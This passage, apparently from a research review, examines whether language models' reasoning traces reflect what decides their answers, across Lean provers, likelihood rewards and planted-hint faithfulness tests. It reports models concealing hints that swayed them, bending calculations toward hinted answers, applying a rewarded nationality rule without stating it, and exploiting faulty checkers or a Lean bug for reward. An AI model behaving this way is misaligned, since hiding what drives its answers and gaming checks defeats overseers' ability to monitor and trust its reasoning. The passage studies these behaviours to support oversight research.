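The reliability of mechanical checking depends on the program that runs Lean. Ren and colleagues first reported that the 7-billion-parameter model had an unexpected skill, which let it solve 13 Putnam problems that the large model had failed to solve. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion thread started by Andy Jiang, Lean users found that published examples of this skill were not proofs. The examples used a command that left a gap and, in the old version of Lean that the researchers ran, hid the warning about it. According to the thread, the researchers later acknowledged the fault in their paper. Lean's core had never accepted the examples, and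 stricter checking programs caught them. Such a fault is therefore easier to repair than a grader's poor judgement, though reinforcement learning will train a model to exploit it until someone notices.

### Accuracy with and without a trace

Ren and colleagues also tested both models in a mode that writes the proof immediately. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), which describes an earlier version, had already credited traces with improving the planning of proofs. The table shows the share of 244 competition-style problems in the miniF2F test set for which at least one attempt succeeded:

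| Attempts per problem | 7 billion, no trace | 7 billion, trace | 671 billion, no trace | 671 billion, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

With a single attempt, the trace adds two or three points, hardly more than the variation between repeated runs. With 8,192 attempts, it adds almost 11 points for the large model. The single-attempt score is an average success rate, while the score for thousands of attempts measures how many problems the model can solve at all. The trace seems to let the model solve more problems without making a typical attempt much more likely to succeed.

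Extra computation alone doesn't explain this. The large model writes about nine times as much text per attempt with a trace, so 1,024 attempts without a trace use more than three times as many tokens as 32 attempts with one. They still solve fewer problems (76.7% compared with 82.4%).

The difference is greater on harder problems. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 formalised Putnam problems, the large model solved 16 without a trace and 49 with one, in 1,024 attempts each. An independent check confirmed the 49 proofs, but two of the formal statements were too easy, so the corrected count is 47. Newer provers score higher. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), for example, solved 89.8% of miniF2F in 32 attempts.

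This is the most direct evidence that traces help models write proofs, but the two modes were trained differently. The mode without a trace learned by imitating its own successful proofs, while the reinforcement learning stage trained the mode with a trace. Some of the gap may come from that stage. Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments avoided this problem by using the same method to train the same model in both ways.

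Even in the mode without a trace, the large model often reasoned informally, putting short plain-language comments between the lines of its Lean code. Its proofs were also longer than the small model's. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that writes such comments by design. It writes a hidden trace before each step but cannot read that trace later, so the comments are its only record of earlier thinking. The developers required comments at first, and the model kept writing them when it was rewarded only for successful proofs. They conclude that the comments help the search. That is plausible, but the model might also have kept a habit that neither helped nor hurt.

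### What remains unknown about a single proof

An average gain doesn't show whether a particular proof came from its trace. On miniF2F, the large model proved 217 theorems with a trace and 191 without one. It therefore needed the trace mode for at least 26 of the 217, but could have proved as many as 191 of them without it. For those, the trace may have guided the proof, or the model may have produced much the same proof anyway. Even for the rest, the comparison doesn't show which part of the trace mattered.

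*Aristotle* comes closer to an answer for individual goals. Its developers vary how much hidden reasoning the prover may write, which helps them tell when reasoning is important for proving a goal, and they train only on traces that seem useful. This can show that some reasoning was needed, but not that the proof followed the content of that reasoning.

To find that out, an experimenter would have to edit or cut the trace and then let the model write its proof. A limited search found no published test of this kind on a model trained on proofs. *MathAdv* examines how plain-language hints affect formal proofs, but those hints don't come from the model's own trace.

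Lanham and colleagues' tests would need some changes for proofs. They measure how often altering the trace changes the answer, but two proofs of the same theorem nearly always differ in wording, even when the trace is unaltered. An experimenter could instead replace a lemma in the plan with a different true one and check whether the new lemma appears in the proof. They could also plant a false lemma and check whether Lean accepts fewer of the resulting proofs. If the acceptance rate didn't change, the model might have ignored the trace, or it might have found and fixed the mistake while writing the proof.

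## Free text: when training shortens the reasoning to almost nothing

Developers can train a model to produce long answers without grading its attempts by rewarding it for writing reasoning that makes a reference answer more likely. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this with proofs and other long texts, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, but with the same reward it stayed long on mathematics problems with short answers.

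### Rewarding a likely reference answer

The model reads a question $q$ and writes a trace $z$. The training program then puts the reference answer $a^*$ where the model's own answer would go, and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each token of it. The reward is the log-probability of the whole reference answer:

$$R = \log \pi(a^* \mid q, z) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t})$$

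Here $a^*_t$ is token $t$ of the reference answer and $a^*_{<t}$ is the part before it.

A model would almost never earn a reward for matching a long answer exactly. Before training, one of the models gave the tokens of the reference proofs a typical probability of about 0.28. At that rate, a 300-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-168}$. Using this probability as the reward hardly helps. If a better trace raises the probability of one token from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of the whole proof rises from $10^{-168}$ to $2 \times 10^{-168}$, which is too small a change to affect the weights. But the log-probability rises by 0.69, as it would for a one-token answer.

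Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with this reward. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers. NuminaProof contains theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca contains everyday instructions with mostly long responses. The table shows the average length of the traces in tokens:

| Training data | Answers | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
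|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Short | 327 | 299 | 222 | 381 |
| DeepScaleR | Short | 355 | 437 | 218 | 533 |
| NuminaProof | Long | 474 | 9 | 226 | 5 |
| Alpaca | Long | 134 | 14 | 84 | 17 |

These counts include the tags around the trace, which take up about five tokens, so Qwen's final traces on the proofs were essentially empty.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same answers by ordinary supervised learning, without traces. On MATH, Llama got 43.3% of the problems right after training with traces and 14.4% after training without them. For the long answers, they compared perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Llama's perplexity on the proofs was 3.04 with either kind of training, and Qwen's was 2.77. The results on Alpaca also matched, because on both datasets only the supervised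 part of the training was left once the traces had gone.

The short-answer and long-answer runs differed in more than answer length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 32 traces per question for short answers and only four for long ones, but when they sampled four on MATH, the final lengths were still 284 and 327 tokens. The short-answer runs also had a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the main long-answer runs lacked. Proving a theorem is also a different task from calculating a number.

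### Why shorter traces earned more reward

Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 questions from a dataset, and compared each trace's length with the reward it would have earned. On the proofs, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less likely than shorter traces for the same question. Pooling all the questions hid this pattern and gave a slightly positive correlation between length and reward. But the training algorithm compares traces for the same question, so it pushed the model towards short ones.

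The traces also shortened at first on MATH, then recovered. When the reward was the plain probability instead of its logarithm, longer traces did slightly better on average, and the initial shortening did not occur. The questions and the answer format were the same, so the choice of reward alone can affect whether traces shrink.

The untrained model also assigned a higher probability to the reference answer straight after the question than after one of its own traces, so thinking lowered the reward at first. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) links the emergence of thinking in training to whether thinking raises the expected reward.

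The researchers tried three ways of keeping the traces long:

- They increased the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
- They penalised every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens.
- They first trained the model to produce reference answers after its own traces, without training the traces themselves, so that it got used to having a trace there.

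The two penalties worked but made the reference answers less likely. After the preparatory training, traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens and perplexity stayed close to that of supervised training. These traces no longer did much harm, but they didn't help either.

### Room to reason inside the answer

One explanation Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider is that long traces are harder to learn from, because the more tokens share a single reward, the harder it is to tell which of them helped. Short traces might then do better early on, until the model learns to write useful long ones. This could explain why traces on MATH shrank and recovered, but not why they never shrank when the reward was the plain probability. If this were the whole problem, keeping the traces long should also have helped.

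The alternative explanation, from the first section, is that a long answer gives the model room to reason while writing it. Some of this reasoning could happen without appearing in the text. An answer like "47" leaves almost no room to do this, so the reasoning has to happen in the trace.

The reward probably makes the trace look less useful than it would be in practice. The model predicts each token after seeing the earlier part of the reference answer, which contains reasoning that the model didn't have to produce. In the counting problem from the first section, the reference answer might be "There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 of both, so the total is 47". When the model predicts 47, it has already seen the three numbers it needs. A trace that worked them out would do little to make 47 more likely, but it could help a model that had to write the whole answer itself.

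To test the explanations, Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest training on answers of intermediate lengths and looking for a transition. If the explanation is room in the answer, longer answers should make traces less useful, even after a lot of training. If the explanation is that long traces are hard to learn from, more training or more samples should bring them back.

But longer answers also contain more words unrelated to the reasoning, which could make the reward noisier. Putting the number first could control for this. "The total is 47, because there are 33 multiples of 3..." is about as long as the version above, but the model has to give the number before it can use the rest of the answer to work it out. If traces survived with the number first and disappeared with the number last, that would be good evidence that they disappear because the answer has room for the reasoning.

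### Much longer training on proofs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a related reward and did get better results with traces than without them. Their method, JEPO, scores several traces for a question together:

$$R = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi(a^* \mid q, z_i)\right)$$

Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.1 after another. The average of the two log-probabilities is −1.20, but JEPO averages the probabilities first, which gives 0.5, and then takes the logarithm, which gives −0.69. A bad trace therefore lowers the objective less if another trace in the group is good.

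They trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on proofs from NuminaMath, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used. At both sizes, models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to unseen reference proofs than models given supervised training for the same number of passes through the data, and this difference lasted until the end of training.

When Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried JEPO on their smaller models, the traces shrank to 34 tokens for Llama and 14 for Qwen, and the results only matched supervised training. They point out that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. So traces that disappear on long answers may not be gone permanently. Long answers may reduce the benefit of a trace, but apparently they don't always eliminate that benefit.

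JEPO's lead may have other causes, though. It used more computation on each pass because the model had to write traces as well as learn the proofs. Its supervised part also trained the model on the same proof after several different traces, and that variety might have helped even if the traces contained no useful reasoning.

Without that supervised part, performance on the proofs levelled off at a worse value, while on MATH the method worked best with little or none of it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model works out a short-answer problem in detail in the trace, so the answer follows easily, whereas the trace for a proof tends to be a high-level outline that leaves the model a lot to work out as it writes. If so, some of the reasoning takes place in the proof even when the trace helps.

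Neither experiment tested whether the models wrote better proofs, and the likelihood of a reference answer is an imperfect substitute for that test. On another set of mathematics problems, Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy without making the reference answers more likely. A good answer can be written in many ways, so a model can get better at the task without becoming more likely to produce one particular wording.

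### The few words that depend on the trace

In long reference answers, most tokens are about equally likely whatever the trace contains. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only about 2–3% depend noticeably on the trace, and often less than 1% in legal contracts. Small random changes in the other tokens' probabilities can drown out the useful signal.

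One of their tasks is to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one case, the model correctly noted in one trace that a section had moved earlier in the paper, and it adjusted the paragraph. In another trace, it gave up. The second trace scored higher on the plain average over all tokens, because the first had lowered the model's probability for a single token, the number "2".

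They therefore give more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary from trace to trace:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_j \, \operatorname{clip}\bigl(\pi(a^*_j \mid q, z_i, a^*_{<j})\bigr), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}$$

$\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the model's certainty about token $j$ across the sampled traces, and $\omega$ controls how strongly $\sigma_j$ affects the weights. With $\omega = 2$, a token with $\sigma_j = 0.4$ counts about 2.2 times as much as one whose certainty never varies. The clipping limits the influence of tokens that are nearly certain or very unlikely. Weighting tokens this way is similar to rewarding the mutual information between trace and output, but it needs a reference answer.

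The first two columns below show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model. The other two show scores on contract review and accuracy on financial calculations:

| Reward | Paper revision | Medical questions | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.1 | 58.1% |
| Average log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% | 73.6 | 66.4% |
| Average probability | 54.3% | 52.3% | 78.2 | 66.8% |
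| Weighted by dependence on the trace | 57.8% | 54.2% | 80.6 | 67.1% |

The weighting improved on the average probability by 3.5 points for paper revision but by only 0.3 points for the financial questions, whose answers are short. That fits the idea that irrelevant tokens are part of the problem with long answers.

Even when training focused on the right tokens, the model sometimes stopped making revisions on the revision task and still earned high rewards. Training compares the attempts at a question only with each other, so one useless attempt can still score higher than another. Xu and colleagues added yes/no checks on the answers and skipped an update when a group of attempts did too poorly on these checks. They also kept only the questions with the most trace-dependent tokens, which for paper revision meant 18% of the questions. With both changes, the judge preferred the trained model's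 revisions 63.7% of the time.

The full method did much better than supervised training, which made the revisions worse than the starting model's. This differs from what Kwiatkowski and colleagues found, but the models here were larger and the researchers used judged quality as their measure instead of likelihood. The reward also worked about as well when they calculated it after both the trace and the model's own answer. That version of the reward doesn't distinguish useful reasoning in the trace from useful reasoning in the answer.

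*OPERA* (2026) instead rewards individual steps of the trace. A step earns credit if it makes the reference answer more likely and contains a word from a fixed list of words that signal reflection. The credit doesn't depend on the size of the increase, which makes small fluctuations harder to exploit. The word list is a weak point, since a model might learn to add these words to steps it would have written anyway.

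### When a judge scores the model's own answer

A developer can also let the model answer in free text and have another model score the answer, much as with the graded proofs in the previous section. In the experiments below that trained models this way, the traces got longer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give accurate answers to questions that need several paragraphs. A program split each answer into separate claims and checked them against web search results. If $F$ of $T$ claims held up, the answer earned

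$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + 0.1 \cdot [\text{a judge prefers it to the starting model's answer}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The "+1" gives the model a reason to write more. A single correct claim earns 0.5, while nine correct claims out of nine earn 0.9.

Both the traces and the answers became much longer early in training and then levelled off. The share of claims that were correct rose from 45.0% for the starting model to 68.1%, and the average number of correct claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. But Chen and colleagues did not train a comparison model without traces, so the longer traces may not have caused the improvement. They also found that existing reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 made more false claims than similar models without traces.

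The judge was necessary because, when the researchers rewarded only the accuracy and number of claims, the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about an immigration lawyer said it knew few details and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, did compare training with and without traces. They used 7,500 real user requests and a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. It saw only the request and the reply. In most runs, the models first learned from example replies written by a stronger model, with or without a trace. The table shows average scores on three tests of open-ended conversation, one of which can give negative scores:

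| Starting model | Before RL, no trace | Before RL, trace | After RL, no trace | After RL, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 8B, no examples | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 7B, no examples | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

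After reinforcement learning (RL), the models with traces did better in every case. The models in the last two rows make the most interesting comparison with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results. Asking them for a trace slightly lowered their scores at first, but by the end of training the traces were associated with a gain of more than five points. In the Llama run, traces and replies both got longer during training. So free-text answers don't always make traces disappear, even when the traces don't help at first.

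It is less clear how much of the gain comes from using the trace when writing the reply. Bhaskar and colleagues found that scores improved as they allowed more tokens for thinking, which suggests that the traces do help. But training with traces might also have improved the model in ways that would remain without them. Reinforcement learning increased the advantage for the two Instruct models, which had already been trained as assistants, but reduced it for the models in the first two rows.

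The traces may also help a model raise its reward score without improving its replies. In tests, models without traces tended to exploit superficial features such as bullet lists, while models with traces used subtler tricks to keep the reader engaged. However, human judges preferred the replies of the Llama model trained with traces to those of the one trained without them, so the gain wasn't only an artefact of automatic scoring.

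Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same questions with different rewards, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the questions. One set of questions came from the web and covered many subjects. After training on this set with a verifier that checked only the final answer, the model won 35.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, and its replies to such requests had a median length of about 440 tokens. After training with a reward model that scored the whole response, it won 47.8%, and the median length was 528 tokens. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, so longer replies alone don't explain the higher score.

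On mathematics questions, the same reward change made the replies slightly shorter and raised the win rate by only 4.4 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when good responses can differ in ways other than the final answer. When they tested the models on MATH problems, response length varied little between rewards.

These models did not write a separate trace, so any reasoning was part of the reply itself. The comparison therefore can't show whether a reward model makes the answer depend more on a trace. It does show that scoring only the final answer can shorten a model's replies to open-ended requests, including any reasoning in them.

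## Hints in the question: whether the reasoning reports what decided the answer

A trace can drive an answer without mentioning what decided it, as in the first section's example of the professor's opinion. The planted-hint tests introduced in that section check for such omissions. Their main result is the disclosure rate, which is how often the trace mentions the hint when the model switches to the hinted answer.

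Most of these tests use multiple choice because it makes a switch easy to detect. The hint names one letter, and a program checks whether the model changed its answer to that letter. Experimenters can use switches to the other letters to estimate how often the model changes its answer by chance. For example, if a model first answers A, the hint points to B, and 6% of the hinted runs end in C or D, then about 3% of runs would have reached B without the hint, assuming chance changes are spread evenly over the other options. The experimenter can correct for those runs.

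A hinted letter is also easy to use, because the model can copy it into the answer without writing anything first. The standard test therefore measures whether the model discloses a hint when it has the least need for written reasoning.

### Disclosure rates and what they depend on

Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025) set the pattern for later work. It used six hints, whose wording Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reproduced in a 2026 replication:

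- The user suggests an answer.
- An earlier reply, which the experimenters wrote in the model's name, gives an answer.
- A black square marks one option in each of ten worked examples and in the real question.
- Invented data about the question includes an answer.
- Leaked grading code accepts only one letter.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning modestly increased how often models mentioned hints, but the gains then levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The algebra in the first section allows for this, because a model can earn the reward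 from the prompt alone by copying the hinted letter.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 four-option questions. The rate at which models disclosed the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts.

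These rates depend heavily on which judge or method is used to classify the traces. Redwood Research could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 result. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found far more disclosure, but when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate came close to the published one. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The ranking of the hints is also uncertain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) got a different order by counting keywords instead of using a judge, and acknowledges that the method could explain the difference.

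Another problem is that a model given a hint to the right answer might have reached that answer without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet hard multiple-choice questions twice, without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Suppose a correct hint raised that number to 40. A model that mentioned the hint every time it needed it, and never otherwise, would disclose it in 24 of the 40 cases, or 60%. The usual correction for chance wouldn't fully account for this, because a model that reconsiders is more likely to switch to the right answer than to another wrong one.

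All thirty models that Redwood Research tested disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 points. It fell to 19 points when the researchers dropped every question that the model ever got right in five attempts without a hint, so re-asking explains part of the gap but not all of it. A right hint can also merely confirm an argument that the model has made for itself, and then it is unclear whether the hint decided anything. (For many of the newer models, the judge saw only a summary of the trace, so their rates don't compare directly with the older ones.)

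### Answering no to both questions

Researchers can also find undisclosed influences without planting a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and separately whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. One answer has to be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, since the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina. But it also answered no to the second question 126 times. In one trace it compared hemispheres, and in another it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

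The full test had 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that kind, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least five points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one where the lean gives the wrong answer.

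By this measure, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The same Claude model's rate was 1.84% without thinking. Thinking may reduce unfaithfulness less than that comparison suggests, because with thinking the model sometimes declined to answer, at least once in ten tries on 27% of the questions. With a larger thinking budget, it declined less often and its unfaithfulness rate rose slightly. Arcuschin and colleagues also estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates could come entirely from ambiguous questions.

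An undisclosed lean doesn't mean that the trace had no effect. In 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts without switching its line of argument, for example by giving a film two different release dates. The answer may then follow from the date in the trace, with the lean having influenced which date the model wrote. The wording of the question might also simply bring different facts to mind. That can't explain the 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. (Both shares are medians across models.)

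The yes/no format makes this fault possible. If the question were "Which of these is further south?", a bias towards answering no could not decide the answer, although the model might favour whichever place came first. Letting the models reply "N/A" lowered the rates slightly for most of them.

The same study looked for undisclosed leaps in harder mathematics, using 215 Putnam competition problems whose answers are difficult to guess. One problem is to find every $n$ for which the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, found a solution for $n = 1$ and tried a single combination for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger $n$, though the trace contains no such examination, and gave the correct answer, 1. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation,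 the model classified it as invalid.

Right answers from reasoning models contained fewer of these leaps than right answers from ordinary models by the same three developers. The problems exclude yes/no answers, which makes the answers harder to guess, but this evidently doesn't ensure that a trace shows how the model reached its answer. The researchers did not edit the traces, so the leap might still have led to the answer, as with the conclusions drawn from a few cases that Mang and colleagues' annotators found.

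### Rewarding a rule that the trace never states

*Do models say what they learn?* describes a small experiment in which the hidden influence comes from the reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, acting as a loan officer, read a description of an applicant, wrote its reasoning, and answered "approve" or "reject". It was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, whatever their finances.

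After about 150 steps of GRPO, the model had learned the rule and followed nationality in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, hardly more than before training, and mostly in a summary of the application.

The reasoning still changed with nationality. For a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the trace described the shortfall as a minor concern if he was Canadian and a sign of financial strain if he was American. The experimenters then took 1,200 traces that didn't mention nationality, kept each one fixed, and switched the nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. So the decisions depended mostly on the traces, and nationality affected them mainly by changing what the traces said about everything else, without the traces disclosing its influence.

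But the model didn't need the trace. It still followed the rule most of the time in a later run that made it answer immediately. A rule that maps one word in the prompt to one word in the answer requires no intermediate steps.

Such a model may keep writing unnecessary reasoning because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text accompanied a reward, whether or not the text helped. This explanation is called *vestigial reasoning*, after organs that have outlived their use. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by luck after remarks about steady employment, and the update makes both the approval and the remarks more likely. Later, the model can get the answer straight from the prompt. Traces with and without the remarks then earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model to drop them unless training penalizes length.

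Wen and colleagues' algebra also applies to whether a trace states the rule, which could explain why disclosure rises and then levels off. Suppose 5% of early traces state the rule and reach the right decision 95% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. The traces that state the rule then get an average advantage of +0.86. Once the model can apply the rule silently, both kinds of trace are nearly always right, so the advantage disappears and disclosure stays at the level it has reached. If no trace ever states the rule, training has no disclosure to reinforce.

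Some evidence from the loan experiment fits this account. The researchers also trained the model on rules about gender, age, education, occupation and income. After training, the model tended to use an attribute more openly in its trace if doing so had correlated with right answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and the researchers call these results preliminary, partly because it is hard to judge whether a trace uses an attribute. The frozen traces also show that "vestigial" can mislead here, because the trace still affected the decision when it was present, even though the model could do without it.

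If training can strengthen only existing habits, first teaching models to disclose their use of hints should help. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested this by training models to admit the influence of hints before reinforcement learning began. The later training rewarded certain wrong answers and marked them with new kinds of hint. Siegel and Turpin explain that without the preparation, the model argues for the rewarded answer instead of acknowledging the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a fall in undetected reward hacking from 88% to 6%.

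### Hints that the model has to work out

Disclosure differs greatly when the model must calculate to use the hint. METR tested this with open answers. It collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers were positive integers, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a right answer with a clue was almost certainly due to the clue.

The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle was a message about a software change that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. METR tested which clues required a trace by making each model decode them immediately. The three clues it had copied from Anthropic's work did not require one, because every model decoded them at least 99% of the time.

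Among 21,272 responses to clues that did require a trace, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither wrote out the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is weaker than disclosure because a model could meet it by showing the calculation but lying about where it came from, for example by writing that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. When the judge required the trace to mention the clue, models did not reliably do so, even on difficult clues.

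Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pressed models to use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more than they usually would.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, repeated a related Google DeepMind experiment on 11 models from six families. The questions were multiple choice, and the hints pointed to wrong options. A simple hint gave the option's letter, while a complex one might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the alphabet numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to option C.

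With simple hints, models chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that option with no hint. With complex hints, the difference was at most five points. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the complex hints, so the smaller difference doesn't show that they became more honest. The judges also applied different standards, requiring the trace to attribute the answer to a simple hint but to show the decoding of a complex one.

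Whether a model needs its trace to decode a hint depends on the model as well as the hint. Dhoot measured how much a trace improved decoding for five families of hint at three levels of difficulty. Most models needed a trace for hints like "(4657 × 3286) mod 4", but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Longer numbers made little difference, perhaps because the answer format makes the task easier. The hint only has to identify one of four letters, so the model only needs the remainder after dividing by 4, which depends on just the last two digits of each number, while an open answer could require the whole product.

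Models usually wrote out the decoding of a hint even when they could do it silently. Concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint. So models cannot be disclosing hints only because they need the written reasoning to decode them. Dhoot suggests that disclosure is partly a habit from training, which further training could remove.

### Disclosure at four stages of training

Testing only a final model doesn't show which stage of training produced such habits. In a follow-up study, Dhoot tested four published versions of OLMo-3, an open model, taken after successive stages of training: pretraining, imitation of worked examples, direct preference optimisation, and RLVR. Each version answered 100 multiple-choice questions that the pretrained model could usually answer. It answered each question 20 times, with a wrong letter planted in data about the question.

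The pretrained model followed the hint in about one response in ten. It had the highest concealment rate, mostly because its traces were empty, came after the answer, or repeated the question at great length. After imitation training, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often but concealed its influence in 43% of those cases, the lowest rate. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the planted answer was different, and then gave the planted answer anyway.

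Preference training raised concealment above 50%. The model now often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation gave the hinted option. RLVR then reduced hint-following to its lowest level and left concealment about the same. The concealment in this model therefore came mainly from preference training, the stage before outcome rewards. These results cover a single series of models and one kind of hint, and other training recipes may produce different behavior.

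Dhoot also compared responses with and without a trace. Reasoning first generally helped the models reject the bad hint, with the largest improvement after RLVR. The version after preference training was the exception, because its traces tended to justify the hinted answer.

### Settling on an answer early

If a hint decides the answer and the trace only justifies it, the answer should already be likely near the start of the trace. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this to detect hidden influences without relying on the trace's content. After each step, they make the model answer immediately and measure the entropy of its next token, which is low when one continuation is much more likely than the others. They average this entropy over the trace, much as Yu and colleagues' CIR averages the probability of the final answer.

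They tested three small models on mathematics and code questions with open answers, in three settings. In the first, a professor suggests the correct answer. In the second, the prompt contains the answer without identifying it as the answer, and the model learns to use it during RLVR. The answer appears as the question's index number in mathematics and at the start of the prompt in code. In the third, the checker is faulty, and in mathematics it also accepts any number divisible by 5. Guessing rarely works when the answer can be any number, but under this checker a random integer passes at least one time in five, and a model that always answers 10 passes every time.

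The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. (If half the cases were shortcuts, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.)

| Setting | Mathematics: GPT-4o reads the trace | Mathematics: early confidence | Code: GPT-4o reads the trace | Code: early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's suggestion | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
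| Unlabelled answer in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Faulty checker | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Early confidence worked best on shortcuts that the model had learned through reinforcement learning. It worked less well on code, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the longer answers. The first token of a long answer may reveal little about the rest, so the answer format affects this measurement, as it did CIR.

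Zhang and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. As in other hint tests, this label can be wrong, because a model can fail once on a question that it sometimes solves. Early confidence also can't distinguish a shortcut from an answer that the model could have gotten right without a reasoning trace.

### From option letters to free text

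Multiple choice also distorts some scores that don't use hints. As a quick substitute for their tampering tests, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, counting more agreement as less faithful reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) applied this measure to three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They found that small models often gave the same answer both times simply because they were biased toward a certain letter.

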